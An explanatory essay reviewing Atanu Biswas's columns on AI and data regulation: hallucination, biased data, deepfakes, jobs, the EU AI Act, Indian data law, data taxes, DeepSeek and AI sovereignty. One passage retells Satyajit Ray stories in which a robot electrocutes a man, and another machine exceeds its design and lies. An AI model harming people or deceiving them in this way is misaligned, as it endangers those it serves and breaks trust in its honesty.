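# Atanu Biswas on regulating AI: the EU AI Act, global governance and India

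## Who is Atanu Biswas, and why does he think AI needs rules?

Atanu Biswas is an Indian statistician who also writes newspaper columns, many of them about artificial intelligence (AI) and data. He is a professor in the Applied Statistics Unit of the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, according to Vidwan, a database of Indian researchers. He mainly researches statistical methods for designing clinical trials of new treatments and interpreting their results. Rankless, a website that profiles researchers from publication records, lists 63 papers by him on trial methods. Its overall count of his papers is less reliable because it includes work on food chemistry that seems to be someone else's. His columns appear in Business Standard, a financial daily, and The Tribune, a newspaper from Chandigarh. The news site Rediff reprints some of them.

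Atanu Biswas, the statistician, wrote the columns. The Tribune's author page and Rediff's reprint of his *Satyajit Ray Had Warned Us About AI!* (2025) both identify the writer as a professor at the Indian Statistical Institute. Business Standard's author page instead carries the biography of a neurologist with the same name.

Biswas writes about many subjects besides AI. In 2026 he also wrote about Tintin and Asterix, world maps and Hemingway's Pamplona, and Business Standard's older list of his pieces, which goes back to 2018, includes many on opinion polls, elections and vaccines. His columns there on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or music) begin in January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, with one on what the chatbot can and cannot do. Later columns covered AI-generated images (April 2023), jobs (November 2023), books (April 2024), the stories of Satyajit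 Ray (May 2025), music (March 2026) and chatbots as company for the lonely (May 2026). Judging by their headlines and summaries, none is mainly about regulation, though Biswas discusses it briefly near the end of the one on images.

Most of his writing on rules is in The Tribune. The newspaper's list of his columns has no dates but seems to run from newest to oldest. In the earliest, from early 2023 or before, he argued for taxing data collection. He wrote about data sovereignty (the principle that data fall under the laws of the country where they are collected), probably in 2024. Around the start of 2025, he wrote about a flexible legal framework for digital data and about the data ethics of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A later column is on AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control its AI technologies independently.

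In his columns about what AI does to people, Biswas describes many harms but rarely asks for a law. The remedies he suggests there are mostly things for researchers and readers to do. Several of the harms support a case for regulation, but he leaves readers to make part of that case themselves.

### Wrong answers and bad data

Biswas's training in statistics shows most clearly in *How generative AI is beset by hallucinations*, a Tribune column from around the spring of 2023. "Hallucination" is the usual word for a chatbot's fluent invention of facts, and Biswas treats it as a statistical problem. In his account, when someone asks for the capital of California, the program uses patterns in its training data to assign a probability to each possible answer. He illustrates this with made-up figures: 82.3% for Sacramento, 2.4% for "California", 1.9% for Los Angeles, 1.2% for San Diego and 0.17%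 for Berkeley. The program then gives the most likely answer, which is usually right. When the data or the method is faulty, the program still produces something that looks like an answer.

Biswas tested ChatGPT by asking it for the four best-known living Bengali novelists. Its answer included Subodh Ghosh, who died in 1980, and Sunil Gangopadhyay, who died in 2012. The chatbot acknowledged the mistake when he pointed it out, but he questions why it could not get such a basic fact right the first time.

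His explanation is that the algorithm failed to search its database properly, like someone with a small net after a goldfish in the ocean. This is wrong, or at least misleading, because a language model that answers from its training alone has no database of facts to search. It produces text piece by piece, using a very large set of numerical weights adjusted during training. This correction doesn't affect the probabilities in his Sacramento example. His remedy is weaker, since he asks only for much more research on the pattern-matching algorithm. Research can make errors rarer, and it has, so the novelists example from 2023 is a poor guide to current models. But a system that picks likely answers will sometimes pick a false one, and the law then has to settle who is responsible for the damage. Biswas does not raise that question in this column.

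He does mention one penalty, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a demonstration. So investors can punish a mistake, at least a public one by a famous company. But a company's share price doesn't fall when its chatbot misinforms one reader about Bengali fiction, and Biswas worries about this kind of scattered harm, in which people lose trust in information generally and their existing biases get stronger.

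Biswas also connects AI with bias in *Unreliable data inevitably leads to flawed conclusions*, a column in The Tribune that is otherwise about official statistics. He draws mostly on *Bad Data*, a 2022 book by Georgina Sturge, a statistician at the House of Commons Library in London. In 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that 100,000 fewer children were living in poverty than when Labour left office, while Labour's Keir Starmer said that 600,000 more were. Government figures supported both men because they used different definitions of poverty. Biswas adds that Nigeria's measured GDP rose by 89% in 2014 when its statisticians changed the base year for calculating it.

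He discusses AI in a single paragraph. He writes that biased training data are a main reason AI systems give biased results, so developers should vet the data for racism, sexism and other discrimination. He then admits that this is "almost impossible to guarantee", given how much data the systems need. He ends by proposing statistical literacy among the public as the remedy.

The poverty example shows that the problem is harder than he allows. Two politicians can both be right about child poverty because they use different measures, and two auditors can disagree about whether a dataset is free of discrimination for the same reason. Any rule that requires unbiased data would have to specify which measure to use. Statistical literacy doesn't solve the problem either, because a person whom a bank's software turns down for a loan cannot inspect the training data.

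### Fake pictures and real artists

*The dark side of AI art* (Biswas, 2023) comes closest to the subject of regulation. The column appeared in April 2023, a few weeks after realistic fake pictures of Pope Francis in a puffy designer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest spread online. Biswas acknowledged that AI images still had a "plasticky" look that gave them away. He correctly expected that look to fade, and he thought political campaigning would get shadier as it did.

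Biswas makes two complaints in the column, one of them about deception. His examples include a sexually explicit advertisement with the actor Emma Watson's face, which an app called Facemega had made possible, and an article that ChatGPT invented and attributed to The Guardian, whose own staff found it believable. He also takes a larger worry from two New York Times writers, that if anyone can manufacture any image, people may stop believing the real ones too.

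His other complaint is about artists and ownership. The photo agency Getty had accused Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The US Copyright Office had also decided that the AI-generated pictures in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, could not have copyright because no human had authored them. (The book's text and the arrangement of its pages kept their protection, which he doesn't mention.) A company may therefore have used artists' work without asking, and artists who use its tool may not own the images it produces.

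Biswas reports other people's proposals for regulating AI but endorses none of them. Elon Musk wanted a body to oversee the development of superintelligence. More than 1,800 people, including Musk, had signed a call for a six-month pause on systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The US Commerce Department was asking the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Biswas repeats a question some people had about the pause, which was what would qualify as more powerful than GPT-4. This is a good objection, because a limit means little until someone says how to measure the thing it limits, but a better definition would meet it. Biswas concludes that it is "never clear" how to regulate AI. He writes that if he saw a picture of Volodymyr Zelensky shaking hands with Vladimir Putin, he would check it with a reliable news source.

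That is sensible advice for a newspaper reader, but it doesn't help Emma Watson, who is harmed whether or not viewers believe the picture, or the photographers whose work is in Getty's archive.

Biswas returns to artists in his March 2026 column *The sound of (AI) music*. Business Standard's summary describes a fear that AI will consume every existing art form, turn out endless "garbage products" and push artists into poverty. By then the worry is more about income than deception, and copyright law and licensing fees can affect income directly.

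### Jobs, and machines that outgrow their purpose

Biswas is much calmer about work. In *AI and the global job market*, Biswas (2023) starts from a remark Musk made to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Musk said that a point will come when "no job is needed". Biswas considers whether Musk is right, and compares the remark with a 1930 essay in which John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work about 15 hours a week.

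He cites other forecasts in which people work less than they do today but still work. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, expected a week of three four-hour days. The economist Justin Yifu Lin suggested a single day of five hours. Biswas also cites a study led by Brendan Burchell at Cambridge, which found that eight hours of paid work a week brought the full benefit to mental health. The consulting firm Accenture estimates that generative AI will affect 40% of working hours, and Biswas points out that this does not mean 40% of jobs will go. He is right, because a task can change without the person who does it losing their job.

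His advice is to "embrace and integrate technology" for the sake of productivity. He thinks AI may also create new jobs, and that a world entirely without work would be closer to a dystopia. But shorter hours are good for workers only if their pay holds up, and Keynes assumed that incomes would rise a lot. The column doesn't discuss taxes, labour law or bargaining power, which partly determine whether the gains from AI go to workers as leisure or to owners as profit. Biswas seems half aware of how much he is assuming, since he sides with Keynes but adds that at least "we may hope so".

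Biswas takes his darkest examples from the science fiction of Satyajit Ray, the Bengali film director. In *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world*, Biswas (2025) retells three of the stories. In *Anukul* (1976), a man called Nikunja hires a robot servant, and the salesman warns him never to hit it. Nikunja runs short of money and tells the robot. Later his uncle slaps the robot, which electrocutes the uncle, and Nikunja inherits 1.15 million rupees. In *Kompu* (1978), a machine built to answer questions acquires feelings and something like a mind. In a story from 1961, the robot Bidhushekhar performs tasks its inventor never designed it for, behaves erratically and lies.

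In all the stories, as Biswas reads them, a machine goes beyond the purpose its makers gave it. He loosely calls this the change from AI to artificial general intelligence. That term normally means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and such a system need not have wishes of its own. He also likens Bidhushekhar's lapses to a chatbot's made-up or racist replies. The comparison is a stretch because, by his own account of hallucination, a false answer needs no intention.

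Fiction cannot show that any of this is likely, and Biswas doesn't claim it can. He names no remedy and says the stories offer no definite solutions. *Anukul* still contains a small lesson about rules, though he does not draw it. The only safeguard in the story is a warning to the customer, but someone else hits the robot.

### Three ways to govern AI

Governments have three broad options for addressing harms like these. The Facemega advertisement is a convenient test case for each.

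A legislature can pass a binding law. The law might require the app's maker to block sexual images of real people, and let a regulator or court fine the company if it doesn't. The leading example is the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law, which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. *Intelligent regulation*, a Business Standard editorial from December 2023, just after EU negotiators agreed on the law, called it the first of its kind and a possible benchmark for the world.

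Under a voluntary commitment, the app's maker promises to block such images, and if it breaks the promise it suffers some embarrassment but pays no fine. The statement on AI risks that governments agreed at Bletchley is voluntary, and so is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The United States relied heavily on such guidance for years. In 2025, ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank, found that the country still had no federal policy on AI regulation, after more than a thousand AI bills in Congress.

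Under sector-by-sector rules, the authority that already oversees a field also regulates AI in it. An advertising regulator would handle the Facemega case, for example, and a banking regulator would handle software that decides on loans. These rules can be as binding as a general AI law, but they differ in who writes them and how much each one covers. Britain has leaned towards this approach, with five general principles for its existing regulators to apply. India has no single AI statute either, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A 2026 commentary from Jindal Global University, near Delhi, defends leaving the rules to experts in each sector, on the grounds that so much about AI is still unknown and that Indian companies already face overlapping laws.

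The sectoral approach is weak when a product belongs to no sector. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, will answer questions about medicine, tax and Bengali novelists in one conversation. A health regulator might take an interest in the medical answer and a tax authority in the tax answer, but no regulator is responsible for the answer about novelists.

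## What does he say about the EU AI Act, the Bletchley summit and global rules?

Biswas says very little about these subjects, as far as his listed columns show. None of the ten titles on The Tribune's list mentions the EU AI Act, an AI summit or an international agreement, and neither do the titles and summaries on Business Standard's list, which runs from April 2024 to October 2026. It is therefore unclear whether he regards the European law as a model, a warning or a first draft, and whether he wants a treaty, a new international body or something looser.

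He may still have written about them. An older Business Standard list ends in January 2023, 15 months before the newer list begins. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, the Bletchley summit a few days later and the EU's political deal on the Act that December all fall in the gap. His columns on AI images and on jobs do too, so he was writing about AI at the time. He also wrote for another newspaper, The Statesman, where *Could AI-powered news anchors steal the show?* (Biswas, 2023) described the AI newsreaders then appearing on Indian television. His Tribune columns on data law could also discuss European rules without mentioning them in the title.

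Biswas mentions the Bletchley summit in his November 2023 column on jobs, but only as the occasion for Musk's remark to Sunak about the end of jobs. The governments at Bletchley had met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* for Time, reported that Sunak had announced, with few details, that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems. The magazine called the result "limited, but meaningful, progress". Early access might help a government find out whether a new model is dangerous, but it would do little about the harms Biswas usually describes, such as fake pictures and wrong answers, which mostly come from ordinary products already on sale.

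He comes closest to American policy in the April 2023 column on AI images, written six months before the executive order. He doesn't say there how he would have answered the Commerce Department's questions about accountability, or what would count as "more powerful" than GPT-4.

Governments soon found a workable way to measure a model's power, by the amount of computing used to train it. The American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as many. The measure is rough, because a newer model can often do more with less computing, but officials can check it. The American rule ended because Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, as part of a turn towards deregulation. The main argument for that turn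 was that strict rules slow innovation, an argument Biswas doesn't consider in his column.

Europe's experience fits better with his view that it is "never clear" how to regulate AI. The Act bans uses such as manipulating people's behaviour and "social scoring" (rating citizens by their conduct). Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) explains that the Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as health, border control, education and justice. In July 2026 the EU amended the law and postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. BasisPoint Insight's *World’s Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten*, a commentary from June 2026, attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready. Without them, a company could know that its software was high-risk but not know in detail what would satisfy the law.

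So "never clear" fairly described the details, even after years of drafting. That lack of clarity is a weaker argument against having a law at all, since the delay left the original bans in force and set new dates for the rest. BasisPoint Insight concludes that governments should design AI rules to be adaptable from the start. Biswas might agree, judging by the headline of his Tribune column, "must be flexible", which refers to a legal framework for digital data. But the column is about data, and editors usually write the headlines.

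On international rules, Biswas only mentions Musk's oversight body and the proposed pause, and he backed neither. The strongest objection to both is that rival states won't comply, in which case a pause mainly helps whoever ignores it. Events since then have mostly supported this objection. The Paris summit of February 2025 was supposed to build on the consensus reached at Bletchley, but it "revealed deep fractures", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling on countries to develop a global framework, and gave them a year to do it.

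Rules can also spread without a treaty or other agreement between rival governments. A company that wants to sell in Europe without building two versions of its product may follow European law everywhere. This is called the "Brussels effect", and in 2024 Chatham House thought the big question was whether it would work for AI. It depends on Europe applying its own rules, which is now at least a year away for high-risk systems.

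## What does he want India to do?

Biswas wants India to have a working data protection law soon, and to keep updating it as technology changes. He is sympathetic to keeping Indians' data under Indian law, and he once made a case for taxing data collection. None of his listed columns has a title about whether India should pass a law on AI itself, so his position on that is an inference from what he writes about data.

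### A tax on collecting data

The tax is the oldest of these ideas. In The Tribune's *Making a case for levying tax on data collection*, Biswas complains that organisations gather as much data as they can, at great cost, and then use only a small part of it. He asks whether society should discourage this, and takes an answer from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary drama about social media. In the film, a former Google employee suggests that a company could pay for the data it collects and processes by the amount, as a household pays for water. The company would then have a financial reason to collect less.

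Another reason, Biswas says, is that the more variables an analyst has, the more pairs of them will seem related by pure chance. He gives no figures, but a dataset with n variables contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 variables make 499,500 pairs. Even if no two variables had any real connection, a test with a false alarm rate of one in twenty would flag about 25,000 of those pairs. His example is Google Flu Trends, a project begun in 2008 to forecast flu outbreaks from searches. He says it failed because people often search for flu-like symptoms when they have something else.

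(One of his own numbers is off. He writes that the world would produce 463 exabytes of data a day by 2025, or about 213 million DVDs. That many DVDs hold one exabyte. It would take nearly 100 billion to hold 463, which only helps his point.)

The water meter seems unlikely to work, though, because the volume of data is the wrong thing to measure. An hour of video of an empty car park can take up more space than the written medical records of a village. The meter would also do little to prevent false correlations. Adding more people to a dataset makes strong chance correlations rarer, while adding more facts about each person creates more pairs of facts that might correlate by chance, and the meter would charge for both. A tax would not have saved Flu Trends either, because it had the wrong kind of data and not simply too much.

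Tax Journal describes another design, a 2021 New York bill that would have charged companies a monthly fee for each consumer in the state, starting at five cents. Officials can count consumers more easily than they can value data. But a company would pay the same for knowing a customer's email address as for knowing everywhere she went that month, so the charge would do little to reduce the data hoarding that bothers Biswas.

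He doesn't propose a rate or say who would collect the tax, and the column never mentions India. India's record with digital taxes is discouraging, since it has withdrawn both its 2% tax on e-commerce operators and its 6% tax on online advertising, which Deccan Chronicle says raised very little. Low revenue is no objection to a tax meant to change behaviour. A more serious problem is that the US government might retaliate, because American companies would pay the most.

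### Whose law the data follow

By 2024 Biswas's focus had moved from how much data companies hold to which country's law applies to it. His Tribune article *How data sovereignty is redefining digital governance* starts with Edward Snowden, who revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was obtaining data from the big internet companies through its PRISM programme. Biswas says more than 100 countries have since made rules on controlling or storing data. He also points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, part of which Congress renewed in April 2024. He says the act "permits" American companies to hand over foreign customers' communications without a warrant, though the government can in fact compel them to.

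He thinks data sovereignty is "crucial" for India to protect privacy and national and economic security, and to resist foreign surveillance. His main Indian example is the government's 2020 ban on 59 Chinese apps, after which the IT minister at the time said India should not compromise on data sovereignty.

Biswas holds that data should be subject to the laws of both the country where they originate and the country where they are stored. Those laws can conflict. Suppose an American cloud company holds an Indian patient's messages, the US government demands them and Indian law forbids the company to disclose them. The company must then break one law or the other. Moving the server to Mumbai wouldn't resolve the conflict, because American law can apply to data that an American company controls abroad. To avoid this, India would need to keep the data with a company outside American jurisdiction,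 which is a much bigger demand than local storage.

It would also benefit Indian companies. Biswas quotes Mukesh Ambani, who in 2019 urged the prime minister to stop "data colonisation" by multinationals and said that Indians should own Indian data. He also cites Ambani's son Akash, the chairman of Reliance Jio Infocomm, on self-reliance in AI. The family controls one of India's largest digital businesses and would gain from rules that hold back foreign rivals. Biswas doesn't mention this, though he readily points out lobbying by Meta and Google. Ambani's "Indians" could also mean either the people the data describe or the Indian company that collected the data, and their interests may be quite different.

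### What he means by a flexible law

Early in 2025 the government published draft rules to implement the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and gave the public 45 days to comment. Biswas responded in The Tribune with *Legal framework to protect digital data must be flexible*. He writes that India "urgently" needs a concrete law, and cites a 2011 World Economic Forum report as saying that nobody can press pause while the problems sort themselves out. But he also wants the law to adapt "easily and continuously", which is in tension with his first demand, because the amount of personal data, its uses and its risks will keep changing. He expects AI, geopolitics and trade to drive some of that change.

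He doesn't say how a law would do this, but his account of data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country) contains an example. A 2019 bill would have made companies keep copies of sensitive data, such as health and financial records, in India. It would also have banned the export of "critical" personal data, which it didn't define. The government withdrew the bill in 2022, after tech companies objected. The 2023 Act only let the government name places where data could not go. Draft rules in 2025 brought localisation back for "significant data fiduciaries", meaning organisations that the government singles out for the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold and the risks they pose to the country. Biswas expects Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to be among them.

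So the law was already flexible, because the ministry could restore by rule much of what Parliament had left out of the Act, without a new vote. A company planning a data centre would have had three different answers in six years about what data it had to store in India. Biswas reports all this but doesn't seem to see it as a drawback of the flexibility he recommends.

The draft rules on children are flexible in a more useful way. Companies must get "verifiable" approval from a parent before processing a child's data, but they can choose how, so the duty can stay the same as the technology for meeting it changes. The same is true of data breaches. A company must tell the people affected "without delay", and it faces a penalty of up to Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) if it failed to take adequate precautions. Rules written this way would give Biswas most of what he wants while leaving less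 for the ministry to decide.

The ministry's discretion matters because the Act also gives the government broad exemptions for its own data processing, on grounds such as public order and national security. Biswas gives these exemptions only one sentence, which is surprising because he starts the history of data sovereignty with Snowden. Protecting Indians' messages from the US government strengthens sovereignty, but it gives them little privacy if their own government can still read those messages.

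He was right about the urgency. The Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, almost four years after Parliament passed it, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a monthly column for a privacy professionals' association.

### DeepSeek and AI sovereignty

Biswas turned from data law to AI models a few weeks later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival to ChatGPT and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. His Tribune article *DeepSeek’s rise spurs debate on data ethics* is mostly about distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of OpenAI's terms of service.

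Biswas has little sympathy for OpenAI. He notes that distillation is standard practice, and that Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues recommended it in a well-known 2015 paper. He also lists the newspapers, novelists and artists who accuse AI companies, including OpenAI, of training on their work without permission, which is close to what OpenAI was complaining about. They include Indian publishers who had gone to the Delhi High Court.

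The hypocrisy is real, but it doesn't show what the rule should be. India has publishers who want strict limits on training and developers who want cheap ways to build models, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had stressed the importance of distillation. Biswas asks how India would handle the issue once it has a "DeepSeek moment" of its own, but doesn't answer. A partial answer came in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, according to the following month's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). The court found, at this preliminary stage, that storing ANI's articles to train a model fell within an exception to copyright.

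He later wrote about AI sovereignty in the months before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *AI sovereignty*, published in The Tribune, warns in its summary line that this sovereignty may prove an "Achilles' heel" for many middle-income countries. It opens by saying that the idea was central at the Paris summit and largely determines where today's huge investments in AI go. The rest is behind a paywall, and the free lines don't explain why middle-income countries in particular are vulnerable.

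One plausible reason is that such countries are rich enough to run banks, hospitals and ministries on AI but not rich enough to build all of it. A foreign supplier, or the government behind it, can then cut them off. In India the gap seems wide. By late July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 hours each. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours, some 70 times that average, to train its V3 model, which came out in 2024. A few Indian projects may get far more than the average, but the whole allocation would cover only about three training runs of that size.

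The American think tank Brookings (2026) doubts that full independence is practical, because the choke points run from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. It recommends "managed interdependence" instead, in which a country works out what it depends on at each level, finds more than one supplier and insists on technical standards that let it switch. This falls short of the independent control in Biswas's definition, but India could achieve it. Under Vaishnaw's plan to run DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, for example, India would still depend on Chinese developers for the model, but users' questions would stay in the country.

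### Control at home and rules abroad

Biswas ends the DeepSeek column hoping that the affair will lead to a reasonable global outlook "and regulations" on how AI uses data. This is the closest he comes in these columns to asking for common international rules, and it fits awkwardly with national control.

The two are compatible if the international part is modest. In the data sovereignty column, he expects "several interesting data treaties". A treaty could settle which country's law applies when an American demand conflicts with an Indian prohibition, and otherwise leave each country's law as it is. Common rules on training and distillation would go further. American companies want to stop rivals from distilling their models, so a global rule might well close off one of the cheapest routes to an Indian model, and India would give up some AI sovereignty by accepting it.

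India also stands to lose a lot if every country keeps its data at home. To explain cross-border data, Biswas imagines a cloud company in "nation alpha" whose call centre in "nation beta" needs customers' account details. In practice, nation beta is often India, where foreign companies run 2,117 technology and service centres employing about 2.36 million people, according to an industry report that Nadkarni cites. Much of that work depends on other governments letting their citizens' data leave the country, and India will find it harder to ask them for this while it restricts data leaving India.

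Of his proposals, the data tax fits worst with AI sovereignty. Developers would have to collect much more text and speech to build models that work well in India's many languages, and a tax by volume would make that more expensive. Parliament could exempt Indian developers, but American companies would call that a tariff. Biswas wrote about the tax at least two years before he wrote about AI sovereignty, and he may no longer favour the tax.

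### India's course, and the case for waiting

The Indian government's position has been no more settled. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that it had swung between leaving AI alone and intervening since 2022. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Two months later the IT ministry said it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. In November 2025 the government chose principles over a statute and issued the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines. In December 2025 it still preferred to rely on existing laws where it could.

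That changed on 11 June 2026, when Vaishnaw said India needed a new law specifically for AI because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. On 9 July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said consultations and drafting would begin. Nadkarni reported that, as of August, the law's form, scope and relationship to existing statutes were still undecided.

Anurag Mehra, a professor of chemical engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had argued against hurrying to regulate AI. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Mehra (2023) thought a comprehensive law would quickly go out of date. His best evidence was that early drafts of the EU AI Act, written before ChatGPT appeared, paid little attention to generative AI. He also thought India could wait to see how rules worked out in Europe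 and the United States, since most fundamental AI development was happening outside India.

Mehra supported regulation based on risk. He wanted the government to list the specific harms India might face and deal with each one through an existing agency or a narrow new rule. He also thought the minister at the time was too relaxed about jobs, given how many Indians do routine work that AI could take over.

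Biswas's demand for flexibility is a partial reply, since a law that adapts easily won't go out of date so fast. But he offers no method for writing one, and admits that "we can at best hope" for such legislation. His argument from urgency is stronger, though it concerns personal data. The harm from a leaked medical record is well understood, and a duty to report the leak doesn't depend on which technology comes next. That is a good reason to have a data law now, but it doesn't show that India needs a comprehensive AI law now, so somebody could agree with both men.

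The 2023 data protection Act leaves gaps that matter for AI. It doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes much of what AI companies collect from the web. It also doesn't specify who is responsible for a chatbot's false statement. When an MP asked in 2026 whether chatbots have the legal protection that online platforms have for their users' posts, a minister replied that it depends on the service and what it does.

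In the three years since Mehra wrote, Europe has postponed the main duties under its AI Act, which supports his doubts about comprehensive laws. But his idea that India can wait now looks weaker. India still has no statute on deepfakes, so victims go to court one at a time. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts that targeted an MP, Raghav Chadha. In August the Bombay High Court did the same for fakes about a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with plainly abusive material before anyone sued. A narrow law requiring platforms to have such a process would satisfy Mehra's test and help victims with less access to lawyers.
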